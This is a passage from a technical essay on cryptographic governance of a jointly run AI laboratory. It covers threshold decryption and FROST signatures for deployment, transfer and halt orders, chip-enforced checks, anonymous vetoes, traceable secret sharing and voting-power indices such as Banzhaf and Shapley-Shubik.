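| B | 9 | 79⁹ = 64 |
| C | 3 | 79³ = 81 |
| E | 8 | 79⁸ = 66 |

Multiplying the contributions gives 23, because multiplying powers adds their exponents and the four shares add up to the key. Dividing 61 by 23, again modulo 103, gives the file key, 34. Nobody has learned the 7 or another member's share. The contributions are useless for any other file, because the laboratory would have locked it with a different random number.

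The members need not see the file key. *vetKeys* (Cerulli, Connolly and colleagues, 2023) points out that key holders can encrypt their contributions for the intended recipient. It also notes that when the membership changes, the holders have to reshare only one decryption key, however many files it protects. But an authorized coalition can always combine its contributions in private and read the file key.

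Because the recipient can copy decrypted weights, threshold decryption protects only models that are still locked, and it cannot separate deployment from transfer.

### Signing a halt order with FROST

A threshold signature authorizes one stated action without revealing any secret, and it has an effect only if some device checks it before acting. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies the best-known method. FROST produces a Schnorr signature, an established type that a device can check with a single public key.

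The charter's halting rule, which lets any two members act, is a convenient example. The specification leaves key generation open, but *Weighted Schnorr Threshold Signatures* (Yandle, 2023) describes how members can generate a key without a dealer. They number themselves from 1 to 6. Each draws a random line and sends every other member the line's height at that member's number. Each member then adds the heights it has received to the height of its own line at its own number.

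| Member | Its line | Height for E (x = 5) | Height for F (x = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 5x | 10 | 15 |
| B | 9 + x | 14 | 15 |
| C | 4 + 8x | 10 | 1 |
| D | 11 + 3x | 9 | 12 |
| E | 6 + 14x | 8 | 5 |
| F | 9 + 6x | 5 | 11 |
| Total, modulo 17 | 7 + 3x | 5 | 8 |

E's share is 5 and F's is 8. The six lines add up to 7 + 3x, so the signing key is 7, though no member knows it. Each member keeps only one number, whereas in Ingemarsson and Simmons's protocol three states each had to keep three numbers.

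That protocol also let a party hand out worthless shares. Here, every member publishes 8 raised to its line's constant and 8 raised to its slope. A publishes 8² = 64 and 8⁵ = 14. E can then check the share it received from A, 10, by confirming that 8¹⁰ and 64 × 14⁵ both come to 93. Multiplying the six members' first published values gives the public key, 72, which the members install in the laboratory's chips.

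Suppose E and F want to halt a model. In the first round, each picks two random numbers, called *nonces*, and publishes the corresponding powers of 8. E picks 3 and 2 and publishes 100 and 64. F picks 4 and 6 and publishes 79 and 9.

In the second round, both members receive the text of the order and the four published numbers. They put these through a hash function, which turns any text into an unpredictable number, to calculate a *binding factor* for each signer. Suppose the factors are 5 for E and 2 for F. The members raise each signer's second published number to the power of that signer's binding factor, then multiply the results by both signers' first published numbers. The product, 100 × 64⁵ × 79 × 9², comes to 81. They then hash the 81, the public key and the order to get the *challenge*, say 4.

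Each signer then calculates a partial signature by adding its first nonce, its second nonce times the binding factor, and the product of the challenge, its share and its multiplier from Shamir's recovery formula. The multipliers for members 5 and 6 are 6 and −5.

- E calculates 3 + 2 × 5 + 4 × 5 × 6 = 133, or 14 modulo 17.
- F calculates 4 + 6 × 2 + 4 × 8 × (−5) = −144, or 9 modulo 17.

The partial signatures add up to 23, or 6 modulo 17, and the finished signature is the pair 81 and 6. A chip checks that 8⁶ equals 81 × 72⁴ modulo 103. Both come to 9, so the chip halts the model. The check works because the shares, each times its multiplier, add up to the key, 7, within the sum of partial signatures. The nonces in that sum hide the key. A different order would produce a different challenge, and the signature would almost certainly fail.

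Earlier threshold schemes for Schnorr signatures were open to forgery. The binding factors prevent this by tying each partial signature to one order and one set of published numbers. A signer must also never reuse its nonces. If E used the same pair of nonces for three orders, its partial signatures would give three equations with three unknowns, and anyone who had them could usually solve for E's share. A signing device might reuse nonces if a ministry restores it from an old backup.

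A signer can still spoil a signature by sending a false number or none at all. In FROST, the others can catch a false number by checking each partial signature against that member's public information, but they cannot tell whether a silent member is refusing or offline. Yandle describes add-on protocols, including ROAST, that start again with other signers until enough cooperate.

A coordinator, perhaps the secretariat, can collect the messages. It learns no secrets, but it chooses the text it sends for signature. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check this text themselves. Wallet interfaces have misled signers who relied on the display.

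### Members with several shares

A holds six shares in the 15-share version of the funding rule. Under plain FROST, it would have to act as six signers, each with its own nonces. In Yandle's version, A uses one pair of nonces, multiplies each of its six shares by that share's multiplier, adds the results and multiplies the total by the challenge. It sends one partial signature, and the finished signature looks the same as any other.

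The same approach works for any linear scheme, because the key is always a sum of shares times known multipliers. In the six-share scheme for deployment, A, B, C and D had shares 5, 9, 5 and 7 and multipliers 1, 3, −3 and 1. If they sign a deployment order, the terms with their shares add up to the challenge times 24, and 24 is 7 modulo 17. The chip performs the same check whatever the access structure. But the published specification covers only Shamir's thresholds, so a laboratory would need cryptographers to verify that the adapted protocol is secure before relying on it.

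Yandle measured both versions with four signers. The last two columns give the times for calculating the partial signatures.

| Shares | Shares needed | Key generation, plain | Key generation, merged | Signing, plain | Signing, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 53 ms | 8.3 ms | 18 ms | 0.8 ms |
| 100 | 66 | 10 s | 0.4 s | 1.7 s | 10 ms |

The second row is close to the charter's funding rule with one share per vote. Even the slower version would take less time than a minister needs to read the order, so a small laboratory doesn't need to reduce its members' weights for speed.

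The software is a greater worry. An audit by the security firm CoinFabrik found two critical and three high-severity problems in version 8.0.0 of Yandle's library, which the Stacks blockchain uses to sign blocks. Simple mistakes in dealing shares are possible too. Peercoin's *Weighted threshold signatures with ROAST* describes how to divide exactly 1,000 shares among ten holders, but its example adds up to 1,001 because it rounds three holdings the wrong way.

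Peercoin also notes that any change in the voting weights requires a new round of key generation. This is less of a problem for signatures than for encrypted weights, because the members do not have to re-encrypt anything and the old shares become useless once every chip accepts the new public key and rejects the old one.

### What the order must contain

A valid signature proves only that an authorized coalition approved a particular text. If that text reads "deploy the new model", the host can choose which model to deploy, where and when. A useful order needs at least five fields.

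| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | A fingerprint of the weights and safeguards | Running another model, or the same one without its safeguards |
| Action | Deploy | Using approval to deploy as approval to transfer |
| Site | The public keys of the approved chips | Running the model in another data centre |
| Expiry | Noon on 1 March | Using the order after members have changed their minds |
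| Serial number | 12 | Reusing order 11 after order 12 has halted the model |

The hash has to cover the filters around the model as well as the weights. Otherwise, a host could replace the filters around an approved model and run a system the members had never tested.

The action field works only if each kind of action has its own key. E and F can sign any text with the halting key, including a deployment order, so the chips must reject a deployment order unless it is signed with the deployment key.

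To enforce the expiry date, the chips need a clock that the host cannot turn back. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how to build such controls into AI chips, lists a reliable clock among the requirements. To check serial numbers, each chip must store the highest number it has accepted and reject any order whose number is not higher. But a chip that never received order 12 will keep following order 11 until that order expires, so orders should have short lifetimes even when the members expect to renew them.

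### Chips that check several states' signatures

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) described in earlier sections are the closest thing to a device that could check such orders. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes chips that would require several states' approval for a large training run, and encrypted weights that only named devices could decrypt. Together, these would let the signers deploy a model without receiving a copy of it. The weights would stay encrypted outside the approved chips, which would run the model when they received a signed order.

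Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a scheme in which every approving state must sign a change of rules. The manufacturer puts each approving state's public key into the chip during assembly. Smaller states could form a bloc that acts as one approver and uses a threshold signature to apply its own voting rule.

The chips must also block any return to old rules. Otherwise a state could prove that it had installed a stricter version and then quietly restore the looser one. Even with this block, a state could delay its own update until its rivals had installed theirs, which is partly why Aarne and Petrie want each version to expire.

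The states must trust whoever builds the processor that checks the signatures. If two blocs distrust each other, each could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock whenever their results differed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests using three processors from different manufacturers and taking a majority vote, which would stop one faulty or malicious processor from disabling the chip.

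Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of devices. If they examined one in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. That might deter a state that needed thousands of compromised devices for a secret training run, but it would do little against a state that wanted to steal a model's weights, which may take only one compromised chip.

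A tamper-responsive case has to protect all of this from a host with physical access. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, only four devices on the market had the highest rating under the main American certification scheme in 2025. They protect small cryptographic processors, and it is unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a state. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat.

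### Programs that count ballots

A chip that checks separate signatures from several states already runs a simple *counting program*. The program applies the voting rule itself, so it can also enforce rules that key shares cannot express exactly, such as a majority of votes cast or Intelsat's 60-day wait.

In return, the members must trust that the program receives every ballot. A lost message can wrongly pass a decision as well as block one, whereas with key shares it can only block one. Suppose seven members decide by a majority of votes cast, with a quorum of four, and three vote yes and four vote no. If the host holds back two of the no votes, the program counts three votes to two and passes the motion.

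The program could wait for a ballot from every member, but then any absent member could block the decision, as with key shares. A deadline would avoid this but give power to whoever controls the clock or the cables. Signed receipts would help a member prove that its ballot had arrived in time, but by then the weights might be gone.

The program also needs its own key to put its decision into effect, and anyone who extracts that key can ignore the vote. Protected hardware from commercial suppliers is a weak defence. Cerulli and colleagues argue that it offers no relevant protection against an attacker with physical access to the machine, and the host of a data centre has that access.

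They propose spreading the key over many machines instead. They designed their system for the Internet Computer, a blockchain. A program sets the conditions for decryption, and the machines that run it each hold one share of the key. No machine can decrypt alone, but if enough of the machines' operators collude, they can decrypt without meeting the program's conditions.

A joint laboratory could use this to combine both methods. Each member would run one copy of the program, and the copies would hold shares under the transfer rule. Even if the program had a bug or accepted a forged ballot, releasing the weights would still require machines belonging to A, B, one of C and D, and one of E and F. The program would add conditions that shares cannot express, such as a waiting period. A coalition that satisfied the transfer rule could skip the wait, but a group that did not satisfy it could not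 release the weights.

### Standards and post-quantum schemes in 2026

The FROST specification, RFC 9591, appeared in June 2024 in the series where internet engineers publish their protocols. It represents the consensus of a research group and is not a formal standard. In the recommended version, a FROST signature is 64 bytes long. Another version produces signatures that can be checked by existing software for Ed25519, a widely used type of signature, so a bank or chip maker would not need new verification code.

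NIST, the American standards institute, is collecting designs for threshold cryptography more generally. It issued its formal call, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), in January 2026. By autumn, it had held three rounds of preview talks and listed 60 preliminary descriptions, including FROST and several other Schnorr schemes. Full submissions must include open-source code and measurements, but NIST had not confirmed the deadlines at that point. The process will lead to a report on the submissions. Brandão and Peralta expect that the report may contain recommendations for later work, so formal standards are probably years away.

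A large quantum computer could break both FROST and ElGamal by finding the secret exponents. The danger is more urgent for decryption, because a spy could copy a model's encrypted weights and its locked file key today and open them once such a computer exists. A forged signature is useful only while the chips still accept the public key, so the members can replace the signature scheme in time if they plan for it.

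ML-DSA, a NIST post-quantum signature standard, produces signatures of 2,420 to 4,627 bytes. Three teams in the call, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, propose ways to produce these signatures jointly. Joint signing is harder than with Schnorr signatures because ML-DSA requires small secret numbers, and Shamir's multipliers make them large. Mithril uses what PQShield's *We are speaking at MPTS 2026* calls "short shares". The Mithril and TALUS teams both report patents or pending patents that may apply, which an international laboratory would have to license or avoid. Other teams, including Amber, Adamas and THQC, propose post-quantum threshold decryption.

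None of the short descriptions in NIST's list mentions weighted voting, and the weighted signatures of Goel and colleagues still need a trusted setup.

A small laboratory can get quantum-resistant authorization without waiting for any of this. Each member can sign with ordinary ML-DSA, and a program can check and count the signatures. Six signatures take up less than 28 kilobytes.

### Designs for the charter's four decisions

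None of the charter's decisions requires a rebuilt key. A threshold signature suits funding decisions because the bank can check the signature without knowing how the treaty weights its votes. It also suits deployment decisions, provided the chips hold the model's weights in encrypted form and check the signed order.

Until such chips exist, deploying a model means decrypting its weights on machines that someone can copy them from, so the members should require every decryption to satisfy the transfer rule. Any coalition that satisfies that rule includes A and at least three other members, so it also satisfies the deployment rule.

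For halting, separate signatures are probably better than FROST. E and F can each sign without exchanging nonces first, which saves time in an emergency. Separate signatures also let a chip enforce the limit suggested in the previous section, which allows each pair of members only one halt per version of a model. The chip must be able to identify the signers to enforce that limit, and a FROST signature does not reveal them.

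| Decision | Design | What the coalition holds afterwards | What the members must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding a training run | Threshold signature with one share per vote | One payment order | The bank, to check the signature |
| Deploying a model | Threshold signature with the six-share scheme | An order for one model, at named sites, until a set date | The chips, to keep the weights encrypted and check the order |
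| Transferring weights | Threshold decryption with the four-part key | A copy of one model's weights, permanently | The recipient, not to pass the weights on |
| Ordering a halt | Two separate signatures that the chips count | One halt order | The host, to deliver the order, with expiring licences as a backup |

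## Secret votes and accountable votes

When E and F halt a model with a FROST signature, the signature does not show who made it, whereas if they sign separately, everyone can see who signed. Members choosing between these designs should ask whether outsiders can see who consented, whether fellow members can, and whether anyone can prove it later.

| Design | Visible to outsiders | Visible to fellow members | Provable later |
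|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signatures | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the signatures |
| FROST signature | No | To the other signers and the coordinator | Only from the coordinator's records |
| Threshold decryption | No | To whoever combines the contributions | Only from that party's records |

In the earlier example, E and F produced the signature 81 and 6. Their nonces, weighted by the binding factors, added up to 12 modulo 17. Adding the challenge times the key (4 × 7 = 28) gave 40, which is 6 modulo 17. C and D would have produced the same signature if their weighted nonces had also added up to 12. A chip therefore cannot identify which of the 15 possible pairs signed.

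The signers do know who took part, because each needs the list of participants to calculate its multiplier. A coordinator who collects the partial signatures also sees who sent them, and could keep a log. But Boneh and Komlo point out in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* that the signers could persuade the coordinator to leave an entry out or delete it afterwards.

Separate signatures need no log, but they take up more space with every signer. An *accountable-subgroup multisignature* is shorter. Each member has its own key, and the signers merge their signatures into one and attach a list of their names. In a simple Schnorr version, the device multiplies the listed members' public keys and checks the signature against the product. It can then apply the treaty's rule to the list. Members must first prove that they know their private keys. Otherwise, a member could choose a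 public key that cancels out another's.

### Reasons for secrecy and for disclosure

The usual argument for secrecy is that it protects weak members from strong ones. Hao and Zieliński (2009), in *The Power of Anonymous Veto in Public Discussion*, illustrate this with a delegate to a "Galactic Security Council" who wants to veto an invasion but fears damaging relations with other members. The fictional example isn't evidence of how often real delegates give in to such pressure, but the worry is reasonable. If F depends on A for trade or defence and A can see how F votes, F may approve a deployment it considers dangerous.

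The argument for disclosing votes is that somebody has to answer for the decision. Boneh and Komlo give the example of a bank where three of five executives must approve a transfer. If the transfer turns out to be fraudulent, the bank needs to know which three approved it. After a harmful deployment, a parliament would want to know whether its government had consented, and a court or a treaty partner might want to know who else had. Secrecy would also let a government tell its allies it had agreed while telling its voters it had refused.

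Publishing only the names of those who consented still reveals who did not, because the body has only six members. The laboratory could make refusals harder to identify by collecting no more signatures than it needs. If it stopped after A and three others had signed a deployment order, the absence of E's signature would not prove that E had refused.

Halts are a harder case because the two separate signatures suggested for them show who ordered the halt, and those members are the most likely to need protection. With FROST, A would know only that two of the other five had signed, which leaves ten possible pairs. But the chips would then have to limit the total number of halts instead of the number each pair orders.

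### Signatures that a tracer can open

Boneh and Komlo designed a type of signature that hides the signers from the public but lets the holder of a *tracing key* identify them. Their scheme covers simple thresholds. No deployment can pass without A, so to use the scheme for deployment, the charter's members could have A sign separately and require a second signature from any three of the other five.

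In the general version, B, C and D first produce a signature that identifies them. A coordinator encrypts this signature so that only the tracing key can decrypt it. The coordinator then attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted text contains a valid signature from enough members, without revealing which ones, and signs the whole package. A chip checks the proof and the coordinator's signature, while a tracer can decrypt the members' signature and see who signed.

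A dishonest coordinator or tracer can expose the signers, but even someone who holds both the coordinator's key and the tracing key cannot make a signature that traces to a member who did not sign. Because the coordinator learns who signed, this job should not go to a member state.

Boneh and Komlo also give a more efficient version built on Schnorr signatures. For five members, its signature would be about 770 bytes, compared with 64 for FROST. A large quantum computer would break both schemes, so anyone who keeps today's deployment orders might later be able to identify the signers of orders that use Boneh and Komlo's version.

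Boneh and Komlo suggest giving the tracing key to a trusted party or sharing it among several. The charter's members are poor candidates to hold it. If any two of them could trace a signature, A and one ally could expose how the others had voted. If tracing took three members, the four behind a harmful deployment could block the trace, because only two others would remain.

A panel of outsiders would be better, such as five judges from different countries, any three of whom could trace a signature. They should use threshold decryption, so that they open only the order under investigation. The treaty would also have to specify what justifies an investigation. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* criticizes the original scheme for placing no restraint on tracing, and adds witnesses to the process. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically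 Private Accountability* (2024) objects to the original scheme's reliance on a single coordinator and a single tracer, and proposes a decentralized version.

### What results and totals reveal

No signature scheme can hide what follows from the result. Every deployment shows that A consented, and every transfer shows that A and B did. If B and C refused to support a deployment that went ahead, they can tell each other how they voted and conclude that A, D, E and F all consented.

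Published vote totals reveal much more about individual votes when votes are weighted. *B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2025) found that in cryptocurrency organisations that weight votes by holdings, raw totals often reveal individual choices even when ballots are secret. Under the charter, 21 coalitions can fund a training run, and ten of them have a total that no other coalition has. For example, a total of 67 votes can only come from A, C and D.

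A total of 68 votes could come from A, B and E or from A, C, E and F. If the laboratory also published the number of supporters, observers could tell which of the two it was. With both figures, they could identify 19 of the 21 coalitions. The other two, ABCF and ABDE, both have four members and 80 votes, so observers could not tell them apart.

Repeated votes can resolve even these cases. Suppose a funding request receives 80 votes, which could come from ABCF, ABDE or ACDEF. The members vote again while B is absent, nobody changes sides, and the total falls to 60. B must have supported the request, which rules out ACDEF. If a third vote, with B present but F absent, gives 75, F must have supported it too, so the coalition was ABCF.

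The laboratory should therefore publish only whether a motion passed. Whoever calculates the total would still see it, as Li and Li (2026) point out. Their paper, *Enforcing Winner-Only Disclosure*, proposes a protocol for weighted votes in which no participant sees the total. Equal weights would also help. If the members counted the 15 shares of the funding rule instead of the 100 votes, totals could not distinguish C from D, or E from F.

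### Private ballots with audits

*Privocracy* applies private voting to computer access. When someone on a Linux server runs a command that needs a protected file, the server requests approval from a group of voters. Each voter's machine encodes the vote as 1 for yes or 0 for no, splits this number into Shamir shares and sends one to every voter, with a proof that the number is 0 or 1. Each machine then multiplies each share it receives by the sender's voting weight and adds up the results, which gives it a share of the weighted total. The server combines these shares to recover the total without seeing any ballot, inside a protected area of its processor that is supposed to release only the decision.

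The system is fast enough for a small laboratory. With four voters, a decision took between 0.2 and 2.9 seconds, depending on network delay, and with about 60 voters it took around 100 seconds. These tests assumed that voters answered instantly, so in practice most of the delay would come from governments deciding how to vote.

Privocracy also allows audits. The voters' machines keep their shares of past ballots, and a majority, with one vote each, can decide to reveal who voted for a harmful command or against a necessary one. But cryptography does not enforce this majority. The system assumes that fewer than a third of the voters are dishonest, and opening a ballot takes one more share than the largest number of dishonest voters this allows. In a six-member laboratory that number is one, so any two members could pool their stored shares and read every ballot without an audit.

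Privocracy's vote counting would also undermine A's veto. A request passes if the yes votes reach a set fraction of the votes counted, and the system can close a vote without waiting for late ballots. If A's ballot came too late, only the other members' 60 votes would count, and a request would need 65 percent of them, or 39, to pass. B, C and F have 40 votes, so they could fund a training run without A. A fixed quota of 65 votes would prevent this. As with other counting programs, a host that took control of the server could also ignore the vote.

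### Anonymous vetoes

Hao and Zieliński's protocol lets members learn whether anyone has vetoed a motion without learning who. It takes two rounds of public messages, the fewest possible if the members share no secrets beforehand. The example below uses powers of 8 modulo 103 again, so arithmetic on the exponents is modulo 17.

In the first round, D, E and F pick the secrets 3, 5 and 4, and each publishes 8 raised to the power of its secret. Each member then multiplies together the numbers published by members before it in the list and divides by those published by members after it. This adds and subtracts the exponents without revealing them. In the second round, each member raises its result to the power of its own secret and publishes the answer. A member that wants to veto uses a new random number instead of its secret, as E does here with 9.

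| Member | Secret | Exponent from the others | Second number, no veto | Second number, E vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | −5 − 4 = −9 | 72 | 72 |
| E | 5 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 81 | 61 |
| F | 4 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 66 | 66 |
| Product, modulo 103 | | | 1 | 30 |

Without a veto, the exponents are −27, −5 and 32, which add up to 0, so the product is 1. Any other product means somebody vetoed. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can tell whether 61 came from E's original secret or a new number. Members must also prove in each round that they know the exponents they used, which stops the last member to publish from cancelling a veto.

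The vetoer stays hidden unless all the other participants work together against it. Hao and Zieliński consider such collusion unrealistic, because a member would have no reason to stay if all the others conspired against it. But in a joint laboratory, a strong member could demand that the others prove they did not veto. A member that did not veto can prove it by revealing its secret, which lets the others check its second number. If D and F complied, everyone would know that E had vetoed.

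A mandatory share gives a member less protection against exposure than an anonymous veto but more power, because an anonymous veto does not lock anything. If B withholds its part of the transfer key, nobody can transfer the weights, but whoever combines the parts sees that B's is missing. B could try to disguise its refusal by sending a false number, but the published fingerprints that protect members from sabotage would expose it.

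The members could use both by voting anonymously first and releasing their shares only if nobody vetoes. B could then object without being identified, as long as the others respected the result. If they released their shares anyway, B would have to withhold its own openly.

### Using shares without a vote

Members with enough shares can also skip the vote and act in secret. Signing an order leaves evidence with the chips that receive it, but decryption leaves none, so if A, B, C and E decrypt a file key in private, D and F might never find out.

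*Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) addresses a related problem, in which a buyer offers money for shares and promises that nobody will be able to prove who sold them. Its scheme lets the owner of the secret identify at least one seller and produce evidence for a court, while preventing the owner from framing an honest holder. To trace a seller, the owner needs both the buyer's program and what the sellers handed over. The scheme offers no protection if the holders working together have enough shares to recover the secret, so it would not catch A, B, C and E.

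Later work assumes that the sellers put their shares into a program, called a reconstruction box, that reveals the secret when someone supplies the missing shares. Hoffmann's *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem* attributes this approach to a 2024 paper by Boneh, Partap and Rotem. An investigator can then trace the sellers by running the box on different inputs. Goyal, Jain and Partap's *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (2025) showed that boxes can easily evade all the earlier guarantees, and proposed stronger schemes that work for any rule made of "ands" and "ors", which would include the charter's.

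*Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures* (Farràs and Guiot, 2025) gives another method for general rules, which does not depend on any limit on computing power. The method hides the access structure from the members (Farràs and Guiot, 2026), but a treaty's voting rule is public. The 2026 paper, *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes*, also proves an impossibility result for boxes that remember earlier queries. These schemes might help if a ministry's share turned up in a program on the black market, but a competent intelligence service is unlikely to leave such a program where investigators can find it.

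*Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) does cover a full coalition that acts too early. In its scheme, any illegal recovery of the secret lets at least one participant prove another's guilt. Participants could normally avoid this by running a joint computation that reveals the secret but none of their shares. To prevent that, the scheme makes recovery depend on a huge number of hash calculations, which a single machine can do quickly but mutually distrustful parties are assumed to be unable to do jointly. At least one participant therefore has to do the calculations on its own machine, and the record of them serves as evidence.

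The scheme has limits that matter for a laboratory. If the colluders send everything to one trusted leader, only the leader can inform on them, and A could be that leader and keep quiet. After the first lawful recovery, the evidence also no longer proves that anyone acted illegally. The scheme therefore suits sealed bids and embargoed documents, which become public on a set date, better than model weights, which should stay secret for years.

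*Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, by Gong, Kate and colleagues, avoids assumptions about how members collude. In its simplest scheme, the first member to prove that it knows the secret receives a reward, and every other member pays a penalty. This discourages self-interested members from colluding, since another member might report first. But if A, B, C and E colluded and A reported first, D and F would be penalized too, although they took no part. Gong and colleagues prove that a mechanism can rule out such mistakes only if every group of some fixed size, smaller than a full coalition, belongs to at most one smallest authorized coalition. The charter's transfer rule fails this test because even A, B and C together could form such a coalition with either E or F.

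These schemes punish collusion mainly through money. Dziembowski and colleagues suggest that holders risk their reputation or put down deposits, which a blockchain program confiscates when it receives valid evidence. This may deter a company that earns fees for holding shares, but a state might accept the loss. If A paid 40 percent of a $20 billion project and put down an equal deposit, it would risk $8 billion, which could seem a fair price for sole control of a model with military uses. A state could also dispute the evidence or refuse to recognise the tribunal.

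Reputation may matter more to a state that wants future treaties, and rewards could tempt officials to come forward even when their governments would not. The other members could also exclude an offender from the next model's key and stop signing licences for the offender's chips. Neither penalty would require a court or a deposit, but the laboratory would lose its largest contributor if A were excluded.

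## Checking whether the encoded rule gives the intended power

Key shares can reproduce a treaty's voting rule exactly and still give members more or less influence than they thought they had negotiated. In the charter's funding decisions, for example, C has three more votes than D, but those extra votes never change the outcome. Before accepting their shares, members can measure how much influence the rule gives each of them and compare it with what they intended.

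### Decisive members and the Banzhaf index

A member is *decisive* in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. A, B and E together have 68 votes, enough to fund a training run, and all three are decisive because losing any one of them would take the total below 65. In ABCD, which has 87 votes, only A is decisive because the coalition would still win if any one of the others left.

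Each case in which a member is decisive is a *swing*. Across the 21 coalitions that can fund a training run, A has 21 swings, B has 9, C and D have 5 each, and E and F have 3 each, which makes 46. The *Banzhaf index* is a member's share of all the swings:

βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

Here ηᵢ is the number of swings for member i. B's index is 9/46, or 19.6 percent. The lawyer John Banzhaf published the measure in 1965, but *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) points out that the statistician Lionel Penrose had proposed essentially the same one in 1946.

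The index treats every coalition as equally likely, as if each member voted by tossing a coin. Under that assumption, a member's chance of being decisive is its number of swings divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, the number of ways the others can vote. For funding, the chance is 21/32, or 66 percent, for A and 9 percent for F.

### The Shapley-Shubik index

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index in 1954. In their model, members join a coalition one at a time in random order, and the one whose arrival makes it win gets the credit. The index is the fraction of all possible orders in which a member gets the credit:

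φᵢ = sum of s!(n − s − 1)!/n!

The sum covers every losing group that member i would turn into a winning one, and s is the size of that group. For example, B completes a winning coalition when A and C have already joined. A and C can arrive in two orders, and the three members after B can arrive in six, so this case accounts for 12 of the 720 possible orders. Each of B's nine swings accounts for 12 orders, which gives B 108/720, or 15 percent.

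| Member | Votes | Banzhaf, funding | Shapley-Shubik, funding | Banzhaf, deployment | Shapley-Shubik, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 45.7% | 58.3% | 34.8% | 50% |
| B | 20 | 19.6% | 15.0% | 13.0% | 10% |
| C | 15 | 10.9% | 8.3% | 13.0% | 10% |
| D | 12 | 10.9% | 8.3% | 13.0% | 10% |
| E | 8 | 6.5% | 5.0% | 13.0% | 10% |
| F | 5 | 6.5% | 5.0% | 13.0% | 10% |

The indices disagree about A because they weight large coalitions differently. The Shapley-Shubik model treats any number of other supporters, from none to five, as equally likely. A's vote is decisive for funding when the other supporters are any group of three or more, or one of half the possible pairs, so its index is (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/6, or 58.3 percent. If coin tosses determine the votes, having four or five other supporters is much less likely than in the Shapley-Shubik model.

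By both indices, C has the same power over funding as D, and E the same as F, but C pays more than D and E pays more than F. If the members contribute 20 billion dollars in proportion to their votes, C pays 600 million dollars more than D. B pays four times as much as F but has no more power over deployment.

Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Banzhaf index measures a member's influence over a decision that affects everyone, however they voted, while the Shapley-Shubik index measures a member's expected share of a prize that the winners divide among themselves. They don't think the random order is a realistic account of how coalitions form, and note that Shapley and Shubik themselves called it "just a convenient conceptual device". The Banzhaf index is therefore probably the better choice for decisions to deploy or halt a model, because the effects reach every member. The Shapley-Shubik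 index would suit a decision in which the winning coalition shared out the laboratory's computing time or licence fees.

### Luxembourg's unused vote

A member can have votes but no power. When the European Economic Community began in 1958, its Council gave Germany, France and Italy 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. A qualified majority needed 12 of the 17 votes. Leech (2002), in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, cites Luxembourg as a well-known example of a member without power, because its vote could never make a difference before 1973.

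Luxembourg could be decisive only if the other states voting in favor had exactly 11 votes between them. The other five states all had even numbers of votes, so no group of them could have 11.

If a dealer had made 17 key shares with a quota of 12, Luxembourg's share could never have completed an authorized coalition. Luxembourg would still have had to guard it, because a thief with 11 shares stolen from other members could have used it as the twelfth. Halving the weights and rounding down gives 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, with a quota of 6. The same coalitions can recover the key, and it is now obvious that Luxembourg contributes nothing.

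Hameed and Slinko call a member that belongs to no minimal winning coalition a *dummy*. Adding a second requirement to the voting rule can give such a member power. If the Council's rule had also required at least four supporting states, Luxembourg would have been decisive in one case, when it joined the three large states but Belgium and the Netherlands did not.

### More power than votes at the IMF

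At the International Monetary Fund, the largest member has a larger share of the power over ordinary decisions than of the votes. Leech calculated that in 1999 the United States had 17.55 percent of the votes on the Board of Governors but 25.4 percent of the Banzhaf power under a simple majority. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* repeats the calculation for today's 191 members and gives the United States 16.49 percent of the votes and 23.26 percent of the power. Japan, China and Germany each have a slightly smaller share of the power than of the votes. A deal approved in December 2023 would raise members' contributions but keep the existing shareholding structure. The US Congress had not yet approved it when Lawder and Shalal reported on it for Reuters in April 2026.

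For decisions that need 85 percent of the votes, the United States has a veto but only 2.91 percent of the power, the same as Japan, China and Germany to two decimal places. Under such a high quota, almost any large member's refusal can defeat a motion, so the veto adds little to its relative power.

Leech separates the power to block from the power to get things done, using measures that the sociologist James Coleman proposed in 1971. A member's power to prevent action is the fraction of winning coalitions that would lose without it. Its power to initiate action is the fraction of losing coalitions that would win if it joined. On the 1999 figures, both were 76 percent for the United States under a simple majority. Under the 85 percent rule, its power to prevent action rose to 100 percent, but its power to initiate action fell to about one in 80,000. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British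 delegation in the negotiations that created the IMF, had warned in 1943 that a high threshold would let small groups block American proposals. Leech recommends a simple majority for every decision.

The figure of one in 80,000 greatly understates how often the IMF can act, because governments don't vote at random. They bargain first, and the IMF rarely holds a formal vote. The 2023 deal, for example, was a change in quotas, which requires 85 percent of the vote. Leech replies that voting strength still shapes the bargaining. That is plausible, but the measure is better for comparing thresholds than for predicting how many decisions will pass.

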